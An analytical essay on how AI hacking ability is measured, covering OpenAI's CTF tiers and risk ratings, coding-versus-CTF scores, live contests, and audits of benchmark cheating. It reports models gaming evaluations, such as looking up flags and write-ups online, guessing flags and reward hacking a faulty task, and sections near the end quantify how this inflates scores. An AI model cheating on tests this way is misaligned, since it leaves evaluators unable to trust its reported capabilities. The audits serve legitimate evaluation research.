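How much consistent success matters depends on the attack. Someone studying a copy of a program in private can fail many times with little consequence, while someone inside a monitored network may be caught after the first few failures. OpenAI reviewed past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each had required consistency as well as skill, because consistency lets an attacker avoid discovery or work at scale. It therefore scores another of its tests, on flaws in real web applications, by single attempts, but it continued to report CTFs as pass@12.

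### A tier outside the risk evaluations

A footnote in both o1 cards and the o3-mini card says that OpenAI waived the rule about non-trivial exploitation for the high-school subset. Tasks at that level could therefore be one-step exercises or textbook examples. The footnote adds that the subset "is not used in any risk evaluations". GPT-4o's 19%, o1's 46% and o3-mini's 61% appeared under the cybersecurity risk heading, next to a Low rating, but the o1 and o3-mini scores did not affect that rating.

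Instead of repeating the footnote, the deep research card says that most of the high-school tasks, and all of the collegiate and professional ones, now met the rule. It reports that the scores reached the Medium indicator but does not say which tiers counted. OpenAI said it did not rate o3 High because the model had insufficient success on professional tasks and failed in simulated networks. No card from late 2024 or 2025 gives a high-school score as a reason for a rating.

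OpenAI does not explain why it kept running the high-school tier. One plausible reason is that it wanted at least one measure that could show progress, to help anticipate future risks, and the harder tiers could not yet do so. GPT-4o and the first o1 models all scored 0% on collegiate tasks and between 1% and 7.3% on professional ones, but between 19% and 43% on high-school ones.

Easy tasks also help check the test itself. If an agent that writes good code can't finish a one-step exercise, the problem may be in the harness. OpenAI noted that GPT-4o sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window, which is weak evidence about how much it knows about security.

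The tier's name is easy to understand, and a reader would naturally assume that a score in a risk assessment helped determine the risk rating.

### Ruling out High from a failure

By December 2025, OpenAI was using three tests to judge whether a model had reached High: professional CTFs, CVE-Bench (a public set of real flaws in web applications) and its own cyber range, a simulated network for practising complete attacks. According to the GPT-5.2 card, excelling at all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that does badly on any one of them is not High.

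Success proves so little because the tests leave out much of what an attacker has to do. OpenAI explained in the deep research card that a CTF player works on a single, well-defined task, gets a hint about how to approach it, and knows that a weakness exists. An attacker on a real network has to pick out the important weaknesses, combine several of them and avoid the defenders. The GPT-5.2 card adds that CTFs do not test whether a model can design and run a whole campaign.

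OpenAI's tests of o3 illustrate the gap. The company built two range scenarios for that card. One imitates the network of a small online retailer. The model starts on one machine and has to reach sensitive data in cloud storage by exploring the network, finding several weaknesses and using them in the right order. The other scenario is deliberately easier and has two machines.

OpenAI ran each scenario with three levels of help: the goal alone, a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. It ran 30 attempts at each level for the retailer scenario and 16 for the easier one. o3 had solved 89% of the high-school tasks and 59% of the professional ones, but it solved neither scenario when given only the goal or the rough plan. It solved both fairly reliably when given part of the code.

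No step in the retailer scenario was new, and OpenAI expected models to have some success with each step separately. Completing the steps in sequence is much harder. If an attack had five stages and a model had a 50% chance of passing each one, it would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time, and there would be about a 39% chance that all 30 attempts failed. A model can therefore be fairly good at isolated exercises and still score zero on a range.

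OpenAI can safely conclude from a failed test that a model isn't dangerous only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. Its system cards describe their results as lower bounds, because a better harness or more attempts could produce higher scores. A lower bound can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, which would require an upper bound.

In several cases, OpenAI's models failed a test at first but later had some success. o1-preview's collegiate score rose from 0% to 25% after the company updated its method. ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, failed all 16 of its first attempts at the easier range scenario, then succeeded once in 30 attempts in a later round. A model with a 1-in-30 chance per attempt would fail 16 times in a row about 58% of the time, so the first result was weak evidence that ChatGPT agent couldn't complete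 the scenario.

In the same round, GPT-5's main reasoning model solved none of five range scenarios unaided, while its smaller version solved the easiest one twice in 30 attempts. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model usually stopped working sooner. If so, a harness that kept it working might have changed the result.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, met a similar problem with an early version of o1. Even after METR adapted its harness to the model, about 70% of the model's failures on METR's general computer tasks were probably spurious, such as failures to use the supplied tools properly. METR therefore did not treat the score as a good upper bound on the model's abilities.

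The 2025 framework tries to close this gap by requiring OpenAI to imitate a capable attacker. Testers must use the strongest available settings and harness, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. The policy also says OpenAI takes the remaining uncertainty into account. These steps make a model's failure more informative, particularly when its score is far below the threshold. If the score is just below the threshold, a later improvement in testing methods could easily reverse the conclusion.

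To help rule out a capability, a test also has to be hard enough for models to fail. When o1-preview scored 0% on collegiate tasks, OpenAI could at least argue that the model lacked an ability that serious attackers have. A score of 89% on high-school tasks supports no such argument, so by April 2025 the high-school tier could no longer help rule anything out. Success on those tasks had never been evidence of a High capability either.

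Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected to the "necessary but not sufficient" standard in *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*. He argued that a developer should treat a model as at least High if it excels at every test the developer has, and that a developer who disagrees should build a harder test. OpenAI is right that passing is not sufficient, since a model could pass all three tests without being able to attack a defended network. But if passing every test never led to a High rating, the developer could use the tests only to clear models for release. Mowshowitz's rule would sometimes lead to unnecessary safeguards, but it would give the developer a reason to build harder tests as its models improve.

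### The end of the tier and the first High rating

OpenAI dropped the high-school tier from its system cards in late 2025. The November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, listed only professional CTFs. In the GPT-5.2 card the following month, OpenAI said it would focus on professional tasks because capabilities had risen and it had invested in more rigorous tests.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5-Codex, an intermediate model, scored 50%, according to Mowshowitz.

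These figures start a new series, separate from the one in the table. In August, OpenAI had called GPT-5's CTF results comparable to those of o3, which had scored 59% even in the professional tier. GPT-5's 27% is far below that, so OpenAI had probably changed the tasks, the number of attempts or some other part of the method. Hacking tasks often take many steps, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to keep working on a single task after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. This may explain part of the rise within the new series.

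Progress on the cyber range was just as fast. OpenAI expanded it to nine scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed seven and GPT-5.2 passed six. Both passed the two scenarios that o3 had failed in April, including the online retailer.

Mowshowitz noted in November that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed an exercise called Leaked Token. The December card lists that result as a failure and says that OpenAI had since fixed the scenario, so the earlier pass may have depended on the fault.

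OpenAI did not rate either model High. It said GPT-5.2's professional CTF results were strong but below the threshold, and that the model had no plausible chance of being High. It also noted that the range had no active defenders who might notice and stop an attack, and fewer distractions than a real network. At about the same time, the company said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

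Within two months, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first launch that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. According to a summary of the card by OwnYourAI, a vendor, the model received this rating because it was the first to pass the thresholds on all three tests. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI did what Mowshowitz had recommended and treated success on every test as enough to require High safeguards. In March, OpenAI extended such safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

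On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations in agentic coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary and published no scores, so outsiders could not tell whether CTFs had contributed to the conclusion.

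The statement uses the rule-out argument to justify adding safeguards. OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5 without High safeguards because their test results fell short. It strengthened Astra's safeguards because the results no longer fell clearly short of Critical, even though nobody had shown that the model met the definition. The company paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training.

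## What a coding score says about hacking ability

The versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in 2024 scored between 90.2% and 91.0% on HumanEval, according to *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public list of its benchmark results. That year, GPT-4o solved 19% of OpenAI's high-school CTF tasks. The number of attempts does not explain the difference. OpenAI allowed ten attempts at each CTF task, and when Gray's *What GPT-4o Can't Code* gave the model ten attempts at each HumanEval problem, it solved all but five (97%).

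### Six models on both tests

OpenAI has published both kinds of score for at least five other models. The HumanEval figures below are for each model's default setting, and the CTF figures come from the previous section.

| Model | HumanEval | High-school CTF | Professional CTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90.2% | 19% | 1% |
| o1-mini | 92.4% | 28.7% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview | 92.4% | 43.0% | 7.3% |
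| o3-mini | 96.3% | 61% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 97.3% | 80% | 41% |
| o3 | 87.4% | 89% | 59% |

The correlation between HumanEval and high-school CTF scores is 0.97 without o3 but only 0.11 with it, because o3 has the lowest coding score of the six models and the highest hacking score. Chance is unlikely to explain o3's low coding score, because it stayed between 87.3% and 88.4% at all three of its reasoning settings. The grader may have mishandled the format of o3's answers, as may have happened with o3-mini in the HumanEval+ study described earlier. Six models are too few to establish any correlation, and OpenAI changed its CTF methods between some of the tests.

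Two Google models show a similar mismatch. OpenAI lists HumanEval scores of 74.4% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 71.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On InterCode-CTF, Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 of the 76 tasks DeepMind used, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62. Google released more than one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so its two scores may come from different versions.

The last models for which OpenAI published both HumanEval and high-school CTF scores are o3 and o4-mini. The company stopped adding models to its HumanEval list in July 2025. The next month, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) left out high-school CTFs because they had become too easy to provide much information about risk.

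The size of the gap also depends on the harness, as GPT-4o's increase from 26 to 71 solved InterCode-CTF tasks showed. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a review, reports that in every benchmark it examined, giving a model an agent harness made more difference than moving to the next model generation.

### Where the tasks differ

A HumanEval prompt states what the program should do, whereas a CTF player usually knows only that a file or website has a weakness somewhere, and has to find it before writing anything. GPT-4o's failures came largely from this search. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the model often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but it often stuck with a strategy that wasn't working or missed the insight the solution depended on.

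Hacking tasks also take more steps, and a model can do fairly well at each step and still fail the task, as happened on OpenAI's cyber range. Long coding tasks pose the same difficulty. In the same round of tests, GPT-4o solved 95% of OpenAI's research coding interview when it had 100 attempts, but 19% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. So part of the gap between HumanEval and CTF scores comes from task length, and a coding test with longer tasks would probably have predicted the CTF results better.

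Hacking is also a different task from the one in HumanEval, where a model writes a new function. An attacker reads somebody else's program, sometimes without the source code, and looks for a way to break it. That takes knowledge of how software fails, which a model can lack and still write good functions.

HumanEval gives the model no tools, while a CTF agent has a command line and must know how to use it. GPT-4o had up to 30 rounds of tool use per CTF attempt. An agent can use tools to test its guesses, but it doesn't always do so. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that models failed to exploit compiled programs partly because they used debugging tools too little and guessed instead.

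Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter coding specialist that does well on software engineering tests for its size. Meta's report compares it with three other open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks from past competitions. With ten attempts per task, Code World Model solved 10, and the others solved 7, 10 and 11. On 12 private exploitation tasks, it solved one, and no other model solved more than two. None of the models fully broke into any of ten Hack The Box practice machines, even with detailed hints. Code World Model's coding skill gave it no clear advantage in hacking. But at least two of the other models were several times larger, so that skill may have helped it keep up with them on Cybench. Meta also used a very simple harness with a 15-minute limit, which may have hidden differences between the models.

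### The case that coding drives hacking

Attackers write scripts, adapt other people's tools and read a great deal of code, so it would be odd if coding ability made no difference. Some of the evidence comes from attempts to predict how well models work as agents. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, with HumanEval as the programming test. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and three weighted combinations of the scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The researchers then fitted the formula

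agent score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three combinations, the βs and α come from the fit, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

Ruan and colleagues applied this formula to AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of general tasks for agents. They fitted it to weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When they converted the weights back to the original tests, HumanEval had a large weight in both cases.

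The study supports a link between coding and agent work in general, but it rests on three predictions, and neither collection is a hacking test. HumanEval scores also rose and fell with all the others, so a large weight doesn't prove that coding skill causes agent skill. The formula also requires models' scores to differ on the tests that go into it, as they did in 2024.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, without using a coding score. They used a future model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its Cybench score. For the second step, they used results from 17 models in a single harness and, for their more optimistic forecast, published scores from better harnesses. The optimistic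 forecast was 66% by January 2026. Three months after that date, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might be too cautious because it ignored gains from letting models reason for longer. Their method treats hacking ability as one product of general ability, an alternative to the idea that coding ability in particular drives it.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release, partly because of its hacking skills. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

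Other results fit this account. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The UK's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The advance was clearest in building exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at it and spending on the search had risen sharply. Building an exploit means writing a working program, so better coding might well help most there. But coding, reasoning and autonomy improved together, and nobody outside Anthropic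 can tell how much each contributed.

Extra training on code alone has had mixed effects on CTF performance. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of models trained to fix software. The 32-billion-parameter version did worse on every CTF benchmark than a general Qwen2.5 model of the same size. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because SWE-agent-LM started from a separate coding version of Qwen2.5. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared models within the same families and found that coding-oriented training sometimes badly damaged CTF performance and sometimes clearly improved it, depending on whether the training material taught the security reasoning the tasks needed. A model can apparently become better at a narrow kind of programming without becoming a better hacker, even if broad improvements tend to raise both abilities.

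Developers would like to improve a model's coding without improving its hacking. Anthropic says in *Claude Opus 4.7* that it experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. The model still scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, up from its predecessor's 53.4%. Anthropic describes it as less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it is also worse at coding, so that comparison can't show whether the experiment worked.

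### Working code and secure code

Whether a model writes secure programs is a separate question from whether it can attack them. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code that had contained each of 150 real security flaws and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. The agents had to replace a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. One set of hidden tests checked whether the program worked, and another attacked it.

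Across six leading models, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote a working and secure program in only 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a working program in 89.1% of tasks and a working and secure one in 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs were vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had similarly found exploitable flaws in over 70% of the working code that agents wrote for its tasks.

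In one task, Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rebuilt a feature that imports uploaded archives. It tested its work carefully and passed all 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests because its code trusted the contents of an uploaded file too much. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol read the same files more safely and passed both sets of tests.

Wu and colleagues chose places where the original programmers had made a mistake, and favoured difficult ones, so these percentages don't describe ordinary software. The original code would have scored zero. Some models also reproduced that code from memory, including the flaw. The study has no comparison with human programmers doing the same tasks.

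The models did best on memory errors, which a careful programmer prevents with checks in the code. They wrote secure code in 34.3% of those tasks but in only 0.7% of tasks about exposing private information, where the programmer has to decide who should see what. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 24.7% to 46.2%, with little loss of functionality. The model could evidently avoid many of these flaws but did not do so unprompted, so insecure code is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to attack.

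### What a low score could rule out

A model that can't write a working program will struggle to hack. GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on HumanEval, and in the first InterCode-CTF tests it could not reliably produce commands that the software could run. A low coding score was therefore some evidence against hacking ability, but a high score was weaker evidence for it, because many high-scoring models, including GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests, hacked poorly.

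Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models that are good at hacking score above 80% on HumanEval, and so do 60% of models that are poor at it. A tester who starts with a 50% estimate that a model is good at hacking should raise it to 61% after a high score and lower it to 11% after a low one. If 95% of the poor hackers also scored above 80%, neither result would change the estimate.

Leading models have now reached the point on HumanEval where an unusually low score is more likely to come from a software fault than from a lack of skill. Coding tests where these models' scores still differ may be a better guide to hacking ability, provided their tasks are sound.

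A low coding score is still some evidence that a small model is weak at hacking, because the model may simply be a poor programmer. But this inference can fail if someone has trained the model to hack. *Cyber-Zero* trained models on examples of CTF-solving, and they improved on every CTF benchmark in the study. A tester who looked only at such a model's coding score could easily miss that improvement.

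## Live competitions and cheating audits as checks on CTF scores

A model may get a correct CTF flag from a published write-up or from memory instead of solving the challenge. Palisade checked InterCode-CTF for contamination because of this concern. Researchers have checked CTF scores in two ways. Some enter models in live contests, where the puzzles are new and human teams attempt the same ones. Others read transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, to see how it reached each flag.

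### AI entrants in live contests

Ji and colleagues tried CTFAgent, their InterCode-CTF agent, on the puzzles from picoCTF 2024. It solved 19 of 46 and scored 1,875 points, which put it in the top 23.6% of 6,957 entrants. An agent from New York University's CTF benchmark solved 12 and reached the top 47.2%. Ji and colleagues don't say whether the agents competed during the contest or had their scores compared with the final scoreboard afterwards, which matters because write-ups appear soon after a contest closes. CTFAgent beat three-quarters of the field by solving 41% of the puzzles, so many entrants must have solved only a few, and the rank makes the agent look stronger than the score does.

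Anthropic entered Claude in the March 2025 picoCTF contest. According to Anthropic, Claude solved 32 of 41 puzzles and came 297th of 10,460 teams. That is the top 3% of all teams, or the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one puzzle. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that an Anthropic researcher started by pasting the first puzzle into the ordinary Claude chat service. Staff gave Claude little help after that, usually when it needed to install software.

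In the same month, the training platform Hack The Box ran a contest between AI agents and human teams, in which Claude solved 19 of 20 puzzles. Claude finished 30th of 161 teams and fourth of the eight AI teams. Such a low place for a nearly perfect score suggests the puzzles were too easy to separate the best entrants. According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, most of the AI agents beat most of the human teams, but the best human teams kept pace. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that in the contests it entered that year, Claude often placed in the top quarter but trailed the best human teams on the hardest puzzles.

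Palisade Research chose harder events for OpenAI's GPT-5. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model finished 25th in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the most highly rated contests of 2025. It beat 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one puzzle. It also came 49th of 474 teams at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF.

In the same year, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own professional CTF tasks. This is compatible with its high rank in Palisade's three contests, because a percentage depends on how hard the tasks are, while a rank depends on how well other teams do. GPT-5 solved only ten puzzles across those contests, but most teams did worse.

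The test conditions also differed. The agent in OpenAI's test had no human helper, whereas Palisade's researchers pasted puzzles into ChatGPT or used Codex, by then the name of OpenAI's coding agent. When a solution failed, they showed ChatGPT the error message and it corrected the mistake. The solving times they report are for GPT-5 Pro, a version that uses more computing power.

Reworr and colleagues call the 93% human experts, which is generous. Of the 715 teams registered for the ASIS round, 347 solved nothing, so the field evidently included many casual entrants. They also point out that GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. Teams of that standard would normally place far above 24th and 26th, so this result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 compares with them at their best.

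The contest gives good evidence about individual puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved one of the ASIS cryptography puzzles in 35 minutes. Only 32 of the 368 teams solved that puzzle, the fastest human team in 25 minutes and the median in almost six hours. However, the human times are measured from the puzzle's release, and many teams probably worked on other puzzles first.

The puzzles in live contests are newly written, so nobody could have memorised the answers. Some evidence suggests that this lowers scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of puzzles and 6.3% of those in live contests, though the live puzzles may also have been harder. In the same study, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published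 solutions.

### Human teams with and without AI

By late 2025, many of the human competitors were using AI themselves. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of the participants at one event did. Hack The Box compared teams that used AI with teams that did not at its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, and announced the findings in March 2026 (Hack The Box, 2026).

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* found that, across all active teams, those with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of those without. Among the top 5% of teams the ratio was 1.69, although the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster. The strongest human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, and the strongest team with AI solved 32.

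Hack The Box concludes that AI speeds up experts without replacing them. The company sells security training, so this conclusion suits its business. The only evidence that people still solved more of the puzzles is one team's lead of four. The 3.2 ratio may partly reflect differences between the teams that used AI and those that didn't.

Pogorelec (2026) reported the result in August in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, alongside data from a newer Hack The Box contest. That contest measured AI use only through accounts that teams had set up for AI agents, and did not compare human teams with AI teams. These accounts produced 4.2% of the flags. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had one, but strong teams may just adopt agents sooner. The count also excludes anyone who only consulted a chatbot. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle in 2026, compared with three in 2025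 and two in 2024, but the organisers changed the puzzles each year.

### What AI has done to student contests

The effect is greatest in contests for learners, because their puzzles are the easiest for a model. In picoCTF 2026, the top fifty teams all solved every puzzle. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, by a group that runs a student hacking programme at the University of Warwick, describes a university contest for beginners. The organisers had told the group that language models were not much help and that the event needed no AI policy. Afterwards, the group ran an agent on the puzzles as an experiment, and it solved twenty in under ten minutes.

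The Warwick group also interviewed three experienced players and organisers. One had helped with an event for younger entrants that supplied an AI model able to explain ideas but not solve puzzles. Many teams tried to make it solve them anyway, failed, and then lost interest in the puzzles. Another interviewee had planned to learn cryptography but gave up because a model could do it all. The group also gives examples of benefits, such as a less experienced player who was stuck on an unfamiliar restriction in a puzzle, learned from an AI assistant what kind of problem it was, and could keep working. These anecdotes cannot show how common either outcome is.

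Organisers have responded in different ways:

- LakeCTF, a contest run by the Swiss university EPFL, banned generative AI completely. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* argues that beginners lose the motivation to learn when their peers solve a puzzle with a single request to ChatGPT. One of the contest's founders told EPFL that players had welcomed the ban, though players who disliked it may have stayed away.
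- UMassCTF created a separate "Old Fashioned" division in 2026. Entrants could ask chatbots for explanations or debugging help but could not hand a puzzle to an autonomous agent. The division had no prizes, because the organisers feared that prizes would encourage cheating.
- The International Capture The Flag competition, which has a high-school division, added puzzles about AI agents in 2026, according to UCSB's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026).

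Because of these changes, a model's rank in an open contest in 2026 is partly a comparison with other AI users, rather than mostly with people as it was in 2024 and early 2025. A ban could restore the human comparison, but only if organisers can enforce it.

### Cybench, from 17.5% to saturation

Auditors can check transcripts for cheating without comparing models to humans. Most of the published audits concern Cybench, whose 40 tasks are public and often have write-ups online. The 2024 Cybench paper tested eight models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5%) without step-by-step guidance. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the tasks and called the benchmark "saturated". Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) object in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic calculated this score without checking the transcripts for cheating.

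Testers already had reason to check for cheating. In September 2024, OpenAI's first *o1 System Card* described a case of reward hacking in which o1-preview obtained the flag for a faulty CTF task without solving the puzzle as intended.

The first large audit came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, in November 2025. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what testers intend a task to measure and how they built it. CAISI used a language model to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, CAISI found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, all involving flags or walkthroughs that the models had found online. These made up 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, which implies more than a thousand transcripts in all. CAISI treats the figure as a lower bound because its search could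 have missed some cases.

Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, but none of the guesses were right. Successful cheating was more common on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench than on Cybench, occurring in 4.8% of transcripts.

Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode, an AI security company, published their audit in July 2026. They had 22 models attempt 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks once under each of three sets of instructions. The first set did not mention cheating. The second told the models to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. The third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. Of the 1,518 resulting transcripts, 1,495 were usable. A language model reviewed each one for cheating, a program searched for signs of cheating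 that the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

Under the first set of instructions, 78 of the 210 attempts that ended in a correct flag, or 37.1%, involved cheating. Twenty-one of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once.

### Why 0.3% and 37.1% can both be right

The audits' cheating rates differ partly because they use different denominators. CAISI divided by all transcripts, including failures, while Kouremetis and colleagues divided by passes. The table also includes Meerkat, an April 2026 audit cited by Kouremetis and colleagues.

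| Audit | Cases of cheating | Counted out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 4 | All Cybench transcripts | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | 16 | 464 passes | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, no mention of cheating | 78 | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, no mention of cheating | 78 | 506 attempts | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, all three sets of instructions | 119 | 1,495 attempts | 8.0% |

Counted in CAISI's way, the 37.1% becomes 15.4%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure.

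The two groups' definitions of cheating explain more of the gap between their figures. CAISI counted an attempt only if the model passed because it had cheated. Kouremetis and colleagues at Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had tried to cheat, such as by searching for a write-up of that puzzle, whether or not the search helped. A model that searched, found nothing and then solved the puzzle properly would appear in Dreadnode's figure but not in CAISI's.

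Agents in both audits could reach the internet, but Dreadnode's had easier access. CAISI's agents had to use a general command line and Python, while Dreadnode's had tools made for searching and reading web pages. Of the cheating Dreadnode found under its first set of instructions, 96% involved the web. Its choice of tasks may also have affected how much cheating it found, because it left out the easiest puzzles, whose answers a model has little need to look up, as well as the hardest.

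The two audits also covered different models. CAISI's logs came mostly from older models, but its four cases all came from two of the more recent ones. Only DeepSeek's R1-0528 appears in both audits, and neither found it cheating successfully. But that model passed almost nothing in Dreadnode's tests, so this is weak evidence that the audits agree.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' default instructions may have discouraged cheating. That doesn't seem to explain CAISI's low figure. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that its earlier Cybench instructions did not tell models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. In both audits, therefore, "cheating" includes behaviour that nobody had forbidden.

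How often GPT-5.4 tried to cheat varied widely with the test and its instructions. In Dreadnode's tests, it tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks when the instructions didn't mention cheating, on 30.4% with the mild warning and on 8.7% with the severe one. On a separate set of hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the figure was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

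### How much cheating inflates a score

Kouremetis and colleagues propose reporting a "solve rate" that counts only passes without any sign of cheating. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models had an average pass rate of 41.5% but a solve rate of 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two without cheating, which the paper describes as a fivefold inflation of its score.

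The rest of the experiment suggests that the true inflation was smaller. With the mild warning, GPT-5.4 passed eleven tasks, nine of them without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight clean solves to twenty. These models could evidently solve many of the puzzles on which they had cheated. Across all 22 models, the severe warning raised clean solves from 132 to 174, or 34.4% of tasks. If that is close to the models' real ability under these conditions, the original 41.5% score was about seven percentage points too high, and the original clean-solve rate of 26.1% was about eight points too low.

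The results for single models are less certain, because each model attempted each task only once. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a score could change by up to four tasks out of 23 through chance alone.

Dreadnode's results also don't settle whether Cybench is saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 tasks with no warning and solved 17 cleanly with the severe warning. Both figures are well below the nearly perfect score Anthropic reported, but Dreadnode's agents had only 30 minutes and one attempt per task. A different harness or more attempts could explain Anthropic's higher score without any cheating.

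### Flags without an attack

In August 2026, Milner and colleagues asked more broadly whether the transcript shows an attack that explains how the agent got the flag. They ran six leading models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Two language models from different companies labelled each step, and people reviewed the cases where the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. Security researchers then rechecked a sample of 92 solves without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the solves labelled genuine and 86.7% of those labelled as lacking an attack.

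The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them supported by an attack visible in the transcript. For another 10.9%, a person confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) had neither kind of support.

The agent came across 151 of those 171 flags in the test environment without carrying out an attack. Only 17 came from contamination, meaning that the agent remembered the flag or found it online. One of the remembered flags was from InterCode-CTF. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, but it described the puzzle as "well-known" and gave the correct flag.

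Counting only flags backed by a visible attack lowered scores on InterCode-CTF by an average of 29.8%, the largest drop among the four benchmarks. But in some of InterCode-CTF's easiest tasks, the solver only has to find text in a file, so reading the flag is the intended solution. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut when a puzzle is trivial. The large drop is therefore better evidence that many school-level puzzles require little hacking than that the models cheated.

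Cybench had the lowest share of recovered flags and the highest share without support, at 31.0%, so a benchmark can be hard and still give misleading passes.

Under the stricter scoring, the six models lost similar shares of their scores, between 17.4% and 22.6%, but their order still changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60. A developer comparing two models with similar CTF scores could easily pick the wrong one as the better hacker.

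### Limiting the shortcuts

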